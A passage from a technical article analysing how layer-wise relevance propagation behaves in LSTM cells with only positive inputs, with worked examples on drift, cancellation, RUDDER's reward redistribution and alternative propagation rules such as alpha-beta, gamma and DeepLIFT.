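where $R_p$ is the relevance of the product, $R_g$ goes to the gate and $R_s$ to the cell input. For a gate of 0.6 and a cell input of 0.5 with $a_g = 2$, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.25, so the gate receives 71 percent. Without rescaling it would receive 55 percent. *RUDDER* also lists a logarithmic version, which favors a factor close to its maximum more strongly and would give this gate 76 percent.

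When the cell input is positive, the gate and the signal each receive a share of the relevance that is always between 0 and 1. This fixes the worst problem with the proportional rule on standard LSTMs, where a gate of 0.8 and a signal of −0.7 nearly cancel in the denominator. But the gate must then pass its relevance on through its own weighted sum, which has a negative bias. If the other cells contribute 3.5 and the bias is −3, the sum is 0.5, so the other cells receive 7 times the gate's relevance and the bias receives −6 times.

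### Two simpler variants

The first variant has no output gate:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \quad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i), \quad c_t = i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1}, \quad y_t = a_h\tanh(c_t).$$

Arras and colleagues propose fixing the forget and output gates at 1 to preserve the Markov property, meaning that later inputs cannot change what an earlier input contributed to the memory cell. A forget gate can erase a contribution afterwards, and an output gate can hide one and reveal it many steps later. In reward redistribution, either would make the credit for an action depend on events that followed it. *RUDDER* fixes the same two gates at 1 in a cell it designs for integrated gradients, but its assumptions for that cell keep a tanh cell input, which can be negative. Only the cell for LRP and the other cells whose memory should never decrease require positive terms.

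The second variant has no gates at all:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad c_t = z_t + c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = a_h\tanh(c_t).$$

Here step $t$'s share of the relevance is $z_t$ divided by the sum of all cell inputs, and no product rule is needed. *RUDDER* describes this cell as one that "perfectly distributes the relevance across the input".

Arras and colleagues write that even this architecture can solve sequential problems, since the cell inputs can learn different biases and specialize on different time steps. This is hard to reconcile with the equations, in which a cell's bias is the same at every step and the final memory is a sum that does not depend on the order of its terms. The cell can count events or add up quantities, but its memory can't record which of two events came first unless the input itself contains the time or some other trace of order.

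### How drift takes relevance from the events

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described drift in 1997 as a training problem. If a cell's inputs are mostly positive or mostly negative, its memory moves far from zero, where $h$ is flat and the error signal vanishes. Drift is possible in the standard LSTM but always happens in the positive-input cell, where it affects the explanation as well as the training.

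Suppose the cell without gates has $a_g = 2$ and processes a sequence of 100 steps. At two steps, an event raises the weighted sum to 3, which adds 1.91 to the memory each time. At the other 98 steps, the external input contributes nothing, so the weighted sum equals the bias.

| Bias of the cell input | Added by each idle step | Final memory | Share of all idle steps | Share of each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
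| −1 | 0.538 | 56.5 | 93% | 3% |
| −2 | 0.238 | 27.2 | 86% | 7% |
| −3 | 0.095 | 13.1 | 71% | 15% |
| −4 | 0.036 | 7.3 | 48% | 26% |
| −5 | 0.013 | 5.1 | 26% | 37% |

At a bias of −3, each event receives 20 times as much relevance as an idle step, so the events would still rank first. But there are so many idle steps that together they receive 71 percent of the relevance. In reward redistribution, most of the reward would therefore go to steps where nothing happened. The *Blog post to RUDDER* by ml-jku, the Linz institute that developed the method, describes the ideal as a memory that stores only relevant events and otherwise does not change. No finite bias achieves this exactly, because a sigmoid never reaches zero.

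LRP correctly represents the contents of this memory, but it measures them relative to an empty memory, which no sequence of 100 steps can produce. With a bias of −3, even a sequence without events would end at 9.5. The two events account for the entire difference between that value and the actual final memory.

These shares depend on the length of the sequence but not on the scale $a_g$, which multiplies every term. At a bias of −5, the idle steps in a 1,000-step sequence would receive 78 percent. Keeping their share below 5 percent over 100 steps requires a bias of about −6.9, which is outside the suggested range. A strongly negative bias also makes learning harder. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.045 at −3 and 0.007 at −5, so the weights of an input that does not yet trigger the cell receive very little of the error signal.

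A negative input-gate bias keeps tanh from saturating but does not by itself reduce the idle steps' share of the relevance. Suppose we add an input gate that stays at 0.047, its resting value for a bias of −3. It multiplies every term, so with a cell-input bias of −3 the final memory falls from 13.1 to 0.62. The slope of tanh there is about 0.7 instead of practically zero, and the network can learn. But scaling every term equally leaves the shares unchanged, so the idle steps still receive 71 percent. Their share falls only if the gate opens selectively. If it opened to 0.95 at the two events and stayed at 0.047 otherwise, the idle steps would receive 11 percent. However, the gate's input is the previous step's outputs, not the event itself, so it can open selectively only when the event is predictable from something earlier in the sequence.

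### Cancellation within a step

The relevance of $z_t$ still has to pass through the weighted sum $W_z x_t + b_z$ to reach the individual inputs, and this sum can contain negative terms. The recommended negative bias always has the opposite sign to an input contribution that helps activate the cell.

Suppose the cell input $z_t$ has relevance $R$ at some step, the bias is −3, and the external input contributes 2, so the weighted sum is −1. With $a_g = 2$, the external input raises $z_t$ from 0.09 to 0.54. Yet the epsilon rule, with a negligible stabilizer, gives the external input a relevance of $\frac{2}{-1}R = -2R$ and the bias $3R$.

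| Contribution of the input | Weighted sum | Cell input | Relevance of the input | Relevance of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.54 | $-2R$ | $3R$ |
| 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.95 | $-29R$ | $30R$ |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | $31R$ | $-30R$ |
| 6 | 3 | 1.91 | $2R$ | $-R$ |

Increasing the contribution from 2.9 to 3.1 hardly changes the cell input but moves the score from $-29R$ to $31R$. The design was meant to remove this instability, but it now occurs one layer further down.

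A tanh cell input does not have this problem when LRP starts from the network's output. Tanh is zero when its weighted sum is zero, so the relevance shrinks along with the denominator. Let $m$ again be the relevance per unit of memory, and assume that it is positive and the input gate is open. With a contribution of 2 and a bias of −3, the tanh cell gives the input a score of $1.5m$, which has the right sign, while the sigmoid cell gives it $-1.1m$. The sigmoid cell input equals $a_g/2$ when its weighted sum is zero, so near that point LRP can divide substantial relevance by a very small number. Making the memory's terms positive therefore stabilizes how LRP divides relevance among steps, but makes the division within each step less stable.

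Stopping the propagation at the cell input $z_t$ avoids the second division. Since $z_t$ depends only on $x_t$, its relevance can serve as the score for the whole step. This is enough for reward redistribution, which needs one number per step, but idle steps keep all the relevance they receive from drift, and the score doesn't show which features of a step mattered. Another option is to change the propagation rule, for instance by shifting activations so that they are never negative, which *RUDDER* also suggests.

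Propagating relevance back to the inputs with the epsilon rule removes the idle steps from the explanation, because their relevance goes to the bias, but it distorts the scores of the events. In the 100-step example with a bias of −3, each event's input contributes 6 to a weighted sum of 3, so it receives twice the relevance of its step. The two inputs together receive 58 percent of the total and the biases 42 percent. A stronger bias of −5 reduces drift but inflates the inputs' scores. Each input then contributes 8, and the two together receive 198 percent of the total, while the biases receive −98 percent.

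### Evidence against the output

A single cell with only positive inputs can only accumulate. If some steps are evidence for an output and others are evidence against it, the network needs at least two cells, one with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight, so the sign of each contribution is set in the output layer instead of the memory.

Suppose a network reads a film review of 100 words with two such cells. Two words of praise activate the first cell and one word of criticism activates the second, each with a weighted sum of 3. The bias of the cell inputs is −5, the input gates rest at 0.047, there are no output gates, and $a_g = 2$ and $a_h = 1$ as before. The cell outputs are 0.238 and 0.152. With output weights of 1 and −1, the network returns

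$$F = 0.238 - 0.152 = 0.086.$$

LRP gives the first cell a relevance of 0.238 and the second −0.152. Within each cell, every step's share of that relevance is between 0 and 1. But a step's final score is the sum of the amounts it receives from both cells, and these amounts have opposite signs. Each word of praise scores 0.088 and the word of criticism scores −0.089.

The cancellation is useful here because subtracting one memory from the other removes nearly all the drift, which neither cell could avoid on its own. The 97 idle words receive 0.060 from the first cell and −0.061 from the second, for a combined score of −0.001. The pair of cells can represent signed evidence again, but it is also sensitive to the starting relevance again. A second word of criticism would make the two memories equal and the output zero. If the evidence were only almost balanced and LRP distributed a fixed relevance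 of 1 instead of the output, the two cells would receive very large amounts of opposite sign, which each cell would pass on to its steps in stable proportions.

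## Does the positive-input design work in practice, and what does it cost?

The positive-input cell has worked on one small reinforcement learning task and one toy-game demonstration. Neither experiment compares it with a tanh cell, so they do not show that the positive cell input itself helped. The best-known results of *RUDDER*, including those on Atari games, come from a different attribution method, and the Atari network had tanh cell inputs.

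### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

The cell's main intended use is reward redistribution. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to maximize its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent must work out which earlier actions led to it. Methods such as Q-learning pass value back one step at a time. An early version of *RUDDER* proves that an action $i$ steps before the end gets no update before episode $i$, and that the first update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $i = 10$, that is a hundred-billionth of the reward. Monte Carlo methods avoid this delay by crediting each action with the return that followed it, but their estimates are noisy because later chance events also affect that return.

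Reward redistribution instead trains an LSTM to predict the return of a finished episode from its states and actions. An attribution method then splits the prediction into one contribution per step, and the agent receives each contribution as a reward at that step. As long as the new rewards add up to the original return, a poor attribution can slow down learning but does not change the best policy. With an ideal attribution, the expected reward from later steps is always zero, so the agent can value an action by averaging its immediate rewards.

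Predicting the return must require the LSTM to store the important events. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door. If every state records whether the agent has the key, the network can predict the return from the last state and ignore the step where the agent picked it up. *RUDDER* therefore proposes using the changes between successive states as input. The key then appears only at the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to store that event, and the attribution can credit it.

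The prediction rarely matches the actual return exactly. The early version of *RUDDER* rescales the contributions to fit the actual return, which produced the rewards of 18 and −16 in the earlier example with four terms. The final version instead describes a compensation reward at the end of the episode. In the four-term example, the steps would keep their original contributions, and the last step would receive an extra 0.95. This correction works equally well for signed and positive memories, which removes one of the main reasons to make the memory positive.

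### Learning to charge before discharging

*RUDDER* used the positive-input cell with LRP on a task called Charge-Discharge. The environment has two states, charged and discharged, and the agent can charge or discharge at every step. Discharging in the discharged state earns 1 immediately. Discharging in the charged state earns 10, but these larger rewards all arrive at the end of the episode. The best policy alternates between the two actions and earns 50 in ten steps, starting from the discharged state. Always discharging earns only 10 from the same start, but the agent can come to favor it because its rewards are immediate.

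The LSTM had five memory cells whose values never decrease. The agent learned from the redistributed rewards by Q-learning or a Monte Carlo method, with 100 runs for each delay length. In the early version, the delays ranged from 3 to 13 steps. A run ended when the agent reached 90 percent of the best possible return, or after 10 million episodes.

The appendix of the final version describes this set-up but gives no learning times. An intermediate version plots them and reports that reward redistribution was significantly faster at every delay ($p < 10^{-11}$) than both a Monte Carlo method and Q-learning with eligibility traces, which pass each reward back over several steps at once. The advantage over Q-learning grew exponentially with the delay.

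LRP on a positive-input cell can therefore produce rewards that are good enough to learn from. But neither competing method redistributes rewards, so the comparison measures the benefit of redistribution as a whole, and a tanh cell might have done just as well.

The task also suits a memory that can only grow. The delayed part of the return is ten times the number of discharges from the charged state, so the network only has to count them. If each input contains both the state and the action, the network can recognize such a discharge from a single step. No gate then has to carry information from an earlier step, which the signal-take-all rule would miss.

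### The Moneybag and the coins

Arras and colleagues chose a task in which the gates matter. An agent moves left or right along a line and can pick up a Moneybag and coins. Coins count only if the agent collects them after the Moneybag, and the reward comes at the end of the episode. The input at each step has four binary features, one each for the Moneybag, coins, moving left and moving right. The LSTM used a positive-input cell with an input gate but no forget or output gate. Arras and colleagues trained it to predict the return, then applied LRP with three product rules.

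Under the signal-take-all rule (LRP-all), the coins received relevance but the Moneybag received none. LRP-prop and LRP-half also gave relevance to the Moneybag and the actions that led to it. In an episode where the agent collected coins without the Moneybag, the coins received no relevance, which is correct because they earned no reward.

The network had learned to store the Moneybag in its memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the Moneybag affects the return only through a gate. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that three coins each add a term with relevance 1 to the counter. At each coin, the gate's weighted sum is 3, made up of 6 from the stored Moneybag and a bias of −3. The cell input also has a weighted sum of 3, and $a_g = 2$, so LRP-prop gives the gate a third of the relevance. If we ignore drift and stop at the cell inputs, the rules would divide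 the total relevance of 3 as follows.

| Rule | Three coins together | Moneybag | Gate biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-prop | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-half | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

LRP-all gives the Moneybag a score of zero, which is misleading because the agent would have earned nothing without it. The zero score also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, since an agent that learns from the LRP-all rewards gets nothing for picking up the Moneybag and still has to discover from later rewards that the coins depend on it. The other two rules reward the pickup immediately, although the gate's negative bias inflates the amount.

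Arras and colleagues note that a little relevance also gets trapped in the cell when it passes through the gates, especially at the first step. In the equations, the first step has no earlier output, so the gate's weighted sum consists only of its bias, which keeps any relevance the gate receives.

### Why the best product rule changed

LRP-all was the best product rule on standard LSTMs. This ranking reverses in the Moneybag experiment, for reasons involving both the network and the task.

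The positive cell input removes the near-cancellation in LRP-prop's denominator. The cell's connections also matter, because they let an earlier event change the effect of a later one only through the gates, whereas in a standard LSTM it can also do so through the cell input.

The arithmetic tasks that favored LRP-all were designed to exclude this kind of event. An older version of the adding problem uses explicit markers to indicate the two important numbers. Arras and colleagues removed them because it is generally unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. The Moneybag works like a marker because it contributes no amount but determines which coins count.

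The experiment shows that LRP-all misses the Moneybag, an event that matters, but it is harder to judge the other rules because there is no agreed value for the Moneybag to compare them against. Arras and colleagues published plots of relevance for individual episodes and did not train an agent on the redistributed rewards. LRP-all might also have missed the Moneybag in the same network with tanh cell inputs, because the Moneybag could still act through a gate.

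Early versions of the cell's specification in *RUDDER* included a tenth assumption, that gates receive no relevance. This assumption would have hidden the Moneybag, and the final version drops it.

### What the larger experiments used

*RUDDER* is best known for large speed-ups on artificial tasks and higher scores on Atari games. Apart from Charge-Discharge, these results do not come from LRP. In the other three main artificial tasks and the 52 Atari games, the reward for a step is the difference between two successive predictions of the return:

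$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}.$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the LSTM's prediction after step $t$. If an action raises the predicted return from 40 to 70, it receives a reward of 30. The rewards add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel. The calculation involves no division, so opposite signs cannot make the rewards grow without bound.

One of the artificial tasks, Trace-Back, has both positive and negative rewards. An agent that opens by moving up and then right loses 50 immediately but gains 150 at the end of the episode. Any other two opening moves earn 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, the two versions of reward redistribution needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes on average to solve the task. Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000, and the best of the reward-shaping methods, which add extra rewards based on a function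 of the state, needed about 36,000.

For the Atari games, *RUDDER* added reward redistribution to PPO, a standard method for training an agent's policy. At the end of training, the average score in Bowling was 192 with redistribution and 56 without it. In Venture, the scores were 1,350 and 820. Both games have long delays between an important action and its reward. In Hero, however, the score was 15,068 with redistribution and 32,383 without it. *RUDDER* attributes the lower score to spurious redistributed rewards.

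The Atari LSTM shares much of the positive-input design. It has no forget gate or output gate, its cell input receives no signals from other memory cells, and its input gate receives signals only from memory cells. But its cell input uses tanh, so the values in its 64 memory cells can fall as well as rise. The cell input's bias starts near zero, where tanh is also near zero, so an idle step adds almost nothing at the start of training, and the memory lacks the steady drift of a positive-input cell.

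This network also uses the identity in place of tanh for the memory's activation function $h$, which makes it possible to compare the two attribution methods exactly. Let $w_k$ be the weight from memory cell $k$ to the predicted return, and assume that the output node is linear. Then

$$\hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1} = \sum_k w_k\,(c_{k,t} - c_{k,t-1}) = \sum_k w_k\, i_{k,t}\, z_{k,t}.$$

LRP gives the same result if it starts from the final prediction, uses the signal-take-all rule without a stabilizer, and stops at the cell inputs. Memory cell $k$ receives relevance $w_k c_{k,T}$, and step $t$ gets the fraction $i_{k,t}z_{k,t}/c_{k,T}$ of it. The memory's final value $c_{k,T}$ cancels, which leaves $w_k i_{k,t}z_{k,t}$. On the Atari network, LRP would therefore have produced the same rewards as the differences, and near-cancellation in the signed memory would not have inflated them.

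### Why RUDDER prefers differences

*RUDDER* gives variance and convenience, not cancellation, as its reasons for using differences. A difference between predictions depends only on what has happened up to that step, so the agent can receive the reward without waiting for the episode to end. Rewards from LRP and integrated gradients also depend on later steps, so random events in those steps add noise to the reward for an earlier action.

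We can see this in a positive-input cell with $h = \tanh$, no output gate and an output weight of 1. Suppose the first event adds 1 to an empty memory. If later events add another 1, the final output is 0.96, and LRP gives the first event half of it, or 0.48. If later events add 3 instead, the output is almost 1, and the first event gets a quarter of it, or 0.25. The difference method gives the first event $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ in both cases. When $h$ is the identity, as in the Atari network, LRP gives the first event a score of 1 whatever happens later. The noise in this example therefore comes from the curve of $h$ as well as from LRP.

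Using differences between consecutive predictions requires the LSTM to predict the return well at every step, not only at the last one. If the prediction changes only ten steps after an important action, the reward is assigned ten steps late. *RUDDER* reduces this problem by also training the network to predict the final return from every partial sequence, which encourages it to store important events as early as possible. When the predictions aren't good at every step, *RUDDER* recommends another attribution method, such as LRP. The positive-input cell is one option in that case.

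Neither *RUDDER* nor Arras and colleagues compare a positive cell input with a tanh one under LRP. A fair test would involve training both kinds of cell on the same tasks, with the same connections and product rule, and would include episodes where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The closest existing evidence comes from the addition task on standard LSTMs, and it suggests that LRP can give a good attribution without a positive memory when it starts from the network's own output.

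### The price of a memory that only grows

A cell without a forget gate can't clear its memory when old information stops being useful. In the Atari experiments, which also lacked forget gates, *RUDDER* divided the games into chunks of 512 steps to save computing time. It reset the memory at the start of each chunk and whenever an episode ended. If a chunk stopped before the end of the game, an estimate of the future reward replaced the missing rewards. This works for training, but an event in one chunk cannot receive credit for a reward that appears only in a later one.

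The positive-input cell also cannot subtract. To track whether a door that opens and closes repeatedly is currently open, a tanh cell can add 1 each time the door opens and subtract 1 each time it closes. Positive-input cells need one memory to count openings and another to count closings, and the network has to compare the two counts.

That comparison gets harder as the memories grow, because tanh flattens. After ten openings and nine closings, the memories would be 10 and 9, and their tanh values would differ by less than 0.0000001. The network could make each event add only 0.05, which would give outputs of 0.46 and 0.42. But after 100 openings and 99 closings, the outputs would again differ by only about 0.00001.

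Counting has the same problem. If each event adds 1, the fourth event raises the output of tanh by only 0.004. The recommended scale $a_h$ does not help much, since it multiplies the output without moving the point where the curve flattens. *RUDDER* uses the identity for the Atari network so that its memory cells can count rewards linearly. A positive-input cell could use the identity too, because it meets the assumption that the activation is zero at zero. The drift would then add a steadily growing amount to the output instead of saturating it.

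Arras and colleagues expect the simplified cell to solve many of the same problems as the standard LSTM, but acknowledge that it may need more memory cells. In their subtraction task, for example, a standard LSTM can learn to return $n_a - n_b$ with a single memory cell and an output layer without a bias. With the same output layer, the output of a single positive-input cell always has the same sign, so it can't produce both the positive and negative answers the task requires.

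Two positive-input cells could do it in principle. The first cell would add up both numbers. The second would store the first number and then use its own output to close its input gate. The network could then compute

$$2n_a - (n_a + n_b) = n_a - n_b.$$

This solution would also bring back cancellation between cells. Under LRP-all, the first number would receive $2n_a$ from one cell and $-n_a$ from the other, which sum to the correct $n_a$. Arras and colleagues leave for future work controlled experiments on what the new cell can represent.

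### A later use of the design

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) uses part of this design in a reward redistribution baseline, which it compares with a method that looks for the decisions that caused the outcome. The test is a simulated watch-repair task in which a decision at the first step determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. The baseline is an LSTM with 16 hidden units and no active forget or output gate. It calculates rewards from differences between successive predictions, not from LRP.

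The competing method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. A statistical test then identifies the parts the agent controls, and the method averages the returns that follow each corresponding decision. Over 20 random seeds, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make the correct decision about 95 percent of the time. The redistribution baseline needed an average of 3,327, and its individual runs ranged from 1,603 to 10,936.

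Selvakumar argues that redistributed rewards are only as reliable as the LSTM that predicts the return, and the wide range of learning times fits this explanation. The competing method benefits from a small, fully visible state whose parts it can test separately. In the study's second setting, where a language model completes tasks with software tools, Selvakumar considers such causal tests intractable and instead uses a simple rule to select the tool calls that change the state.

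The baseline keeps the part of the design that prevents later steps from erasing or hiding what the memory has stored. It does not need a positive cell input, because subtracting each prediction from the next works the same whether the memory rises or falls.

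## Can cancellation be handled by changing the propagation rule or the method instead?

Unlike a new memory cell, which requires training a new network, the remedies below keep the trained network and change only how the scores are computed. Some propagation rules divide relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, so the two cannot cancel in a denominator. Other methods measure differences from a reference or avoid the division. Most of these remedies come from work on image classifiers, and several behave differently in an LSTM. Examples without a named source are calculations from the formulas, not results from trained networks.

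### Rules that treat the two signs differently

The alpha-beta rule gives the positive contributions to a unit $\alpha$ times its relevance in total and the negative ones $-\beta$ times, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-}\right) R_j.$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps only positive values and $(\cdot)^-$ only negative ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ this becomes the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. The gamma rule instead enlarges every positive weight by a factor of $1+\gamma$ and then divides the relevance in proportion:

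$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j.$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the $\gamma$ rule approaches the positive-only rule. The table applies these rules to three units. Each unit has relevance 1 and two positive inputs, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight.

| Rule | Contributions 10 and −9 | Contributions 10 and −9.9 | Contributions 10 and −0.1 |
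|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10, −9 | 100, −99 | 1.01, −0.01 |
| Positive-only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.57, −2.57 | 4.81, −3.81 | 1.01, −0.01 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.82, −0.82 | 1.98, −0.98 | 1.01, −0.01 |

In the left column, the unit's relevance equals its weighted sum, so the proportional rule returns the contributions themselves and its scores need no correction. The other rules make these scores smaller, which hides how strong the evidence on each side was. In the middle column, the relevance is ten times the weighted sum, so the proportional scores are ten times too large and the other rules help.

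The alpha-beta rule gives the same scores in all three columns, so a reader can't tell whether the negative contributions are strong or almost absent. It also needs an exception for units whose contributions are all positive, which would otherwise pass on $\alpha$ times their relevance. The gamma rule adapts better, staying close to the proportional rule when the negative contributions are weak. When they almost cancel the positive ones, its positive and negative totals approach $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ and $-1/\gamma$, which are 2 and −1 for $\gamma = 1$.

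Samek and colleagues recommend choosing the rule by layer. They use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output of an image classifier, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

### The same rules in an LSTM

The gamma rule assumes inputs that are never negative and weights of either sign, as in a network of rectified linear units. If we treat an LSTM's gates as weights, every weight in the memory update $i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}$ is positive, while the cell input $z_t$ and the old memory $c_{t-1}$ can be negative. The factor $1+\gamma$ then multiplies every term and divides out, so the gamma rule gives exactly the same scores as the proportional rule.

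The $\gamma$ rule can even create a near-cancellation in a tanh unit. If two positive inputs contribute 9 and −10, the weighted sum is −1, and the proportional rule multiplies the unit's relevance by −9 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the positive contribution becomes 9.9, the sum becomes −0.1, and the factors become −99 and 100. A rectified linear unit avoids this because it returns zero for a negative sum and so has no relevance to pass on.

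The positive-only rule changes how the memory divides its relevance, but the result depends on the order of the steps. The memory in the earlier example stored the terms 0.9, −0.8, 0.05 and −0.1, so it held 0.9, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 after the four steps. Working backwards from a relevance of 1, the rule ignores the negative fourth term and passes all the relevance to the memory after step three. That memory is the sum of 0.1 from step two and the new term 0.05, so step three receives a third of the relevance. The other two thirds goes to the first step, because the second term is also negative.

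The first step therefore receives 0.67 and the third 0.33, although the first stored 18 times as much. Dividing the whole sum at once would give them 0.95 and 0.05. The proportional rule gives the same scores either way, because the intermediate memories cancel out of its fractions.

### Explanations that barely depend on the output

The main objection to positive-only rules is that they can give nearly the same explanation for every class, as *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed.

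Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying a list of relevances by a matrix. Each column shows how one upper unit divides its relevance among the lower units, and under the positive-only rule no entry is negative. Suppose every layer has two units, which divide their relevance 0.7 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6. One output starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first lower unit has 0.7 in one explanation and 0.4 in the other. After two layers it has 0.61 and 0.52, and after five it has 0.572 and 0.570. The difference between the explanations shrinks because each layer averages the explanations it receives.

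Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, as more non-negative matrices are multiplied together, their product converges to a rank-one matrix, which maps every starting list to the same direction. Their theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit and that no column of the limit is zero or orthogonal to another (two non-negative columns are orthogonal if they have no nonzero entry in the same position). In simulated matrix chains shaped like those of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, products of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

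Negative entries can prevent this. If one of the two units divided its relevance as 2 and −1, and the other as −1 and 2, the difference between the explanations would triple at each layer. The negative shares that keep an explanation specific to its output can also make its scores very large.

To see whether the convergence happens in practice, Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer classifier. They ran three tests:

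- They explained the correct class and a randomly chosen class. For converging methods, the structural similarity of the two maps was very close to 1, the value for identical images. For the other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods produced similar maps even after some convolutional layers had been randomized.
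- They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with pairs of random vectors and propagated both down. Apart from DeepLIFT and the proportional rule, nearly every method brought the two vectors to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

In one image, the positive-only explanations of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" had a total absolute difference of only 0.000371 after rescaling. In the six-layer network, the median cosine similarity for the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1, so the effect doesn't require a very deep network. Allowing some negative relevance did not reliably help. The alpha-beta rule still converged at the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and at $\alpha = 5$ it converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

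The proportional rule avoids this objection because it equals gradient × input on these networks. The objection therefore applies to the rules that were meant to improve on the proportional rule. It is a strong objection because the tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a good explanation looks like. If a map stays the same when the explained class changes, it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another.

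### Mixed and contrastive rules

Sixt and colleagues tested two existing remedies. One, from a group that included some of LRP's original inventors, mixes rules by layer, much as Samek and colleagues recommend. It applies the proportional rule to the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers.

With the mixture of rules, the maps for VGG-16 changed when the weights did. But the upper layers could only strengthen or weaken whole regions of the image, and the details within a region stayed the same because convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule took over. On ResNet-50, which averages over all image positions before its last layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image. Mixing rules therefore helps to locate an object but gives less reason to trust the fine detail.

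Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) proposed the other remedy, contrastive LRP, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, after finding that LRP's maps did not discriminate between classes. The method computes one map for the chosen class and a second for its opposite, called a "dual virtual concept" in *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023). One way to model the opposite is to start the second map from all the other classes. The method then scales the two maps to the same total, subtracts the second from the first and keeps the positive part.

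Gu and colleagues found that this separated classes better than ordinary LRP, though explanations for similar classes remained similar. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps have still converged, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of their content and leaves only a small difference. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the subtraction also credits the wrong input, because penalties from two other classes reduce the relevance of an important hidden unit to zero.

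*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these maps represent the input information the network used, rather than a score for each input. Such a map can still reveal that a classifier relies on a watermark, but it would not be suitable for reward redistribution, which needs amounts of the right size.

### Whether the objection reaches the positive-input cell

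The positive-input cell also multiplies relevance by a non-negative fraction at each time step as it passes it back. Sixt and colleagues expect positive rules to converge in recurrent networks too, because unrolling a recurrent network produces a deep feed-forward network. They leave measurements on LSTMs to future work.

Their theorem does not cover the cell's memory. At each step, memory cell $k$ passes the fraction $c_{k,t-1}/c_{k,t}$ of its relevance back to its own previous state and the rest to its own cell input. No relevance moves between memory cells, so the matrix is diagonal and its columns are orthogonal, which is one of the cases the theorem excludes.

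Suppose one memory cell stores 90 percent of its content at an early step and 10 percent at a late one, while another stores 20 percent at the early step and 80 percent at the late one. The two steps then get scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for an output that uses only the first cell, and 0.2 and 0.8 for an output that uses only the second. Adding more steps that store nothing does not change these scores.

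Drift can still make explanations similar. For example, suppose two gateless cells each respond to a different pair of events in 100 steps, with the same numbers as in the earlier drift table. With a cell-input bias of −1, the cosine similarity between their step scores is about 0.9, because the same idle steps dominate both. The similarity falls to about 0.2 with a bias of −3.

The objection could apply to relevance that passes through the gates. Their weighted sums combine the outputs of many memory cells, so a positive-only rule there would average over cells again at every step. The signal-take-all rule avoids this by assigning no relevance to the gates, but it therefore misses events like the Moneybag.

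### DeepLIFT and the RevealCancel rule

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between a network's output and its output on a chosen reference input. The contributions of the inputs $x_i$ to an output $t$ must add up to $\Delta t$, where $\Delta$ denotes a difference from the reference value. Each input's multiplier is its contribution divided by $\Delta x_i$, and multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do in the chain rule.

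At an activation function $y = f(x)$, the Rescale rule uses the multiplier $\Delta y/\Delta x$. When $\Delta x$ is close to zero, $\Delta y$ is too, and the ratio approaches the slope of $f$. This fixes the epsilon rule's problem with sigmoids when their input is near zero.

In the positive-input cell with a bias of −3, raising an input's contribution from 2.9 to 3.1 changed its LRP score from −29 to 31 times the relevance of the cell input. With a reference input of zero, the cell input is 0.09 at the reference, and the same change raises the score under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule only from 0.86 to 0.96. Idle steps match the reference and score zero, so in a gateless cell DeepLIFT would remove the drift from the explanation without retraining the network.

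The Rescale rule still misses evidence that another input suppresses. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the smaller of two numbers:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

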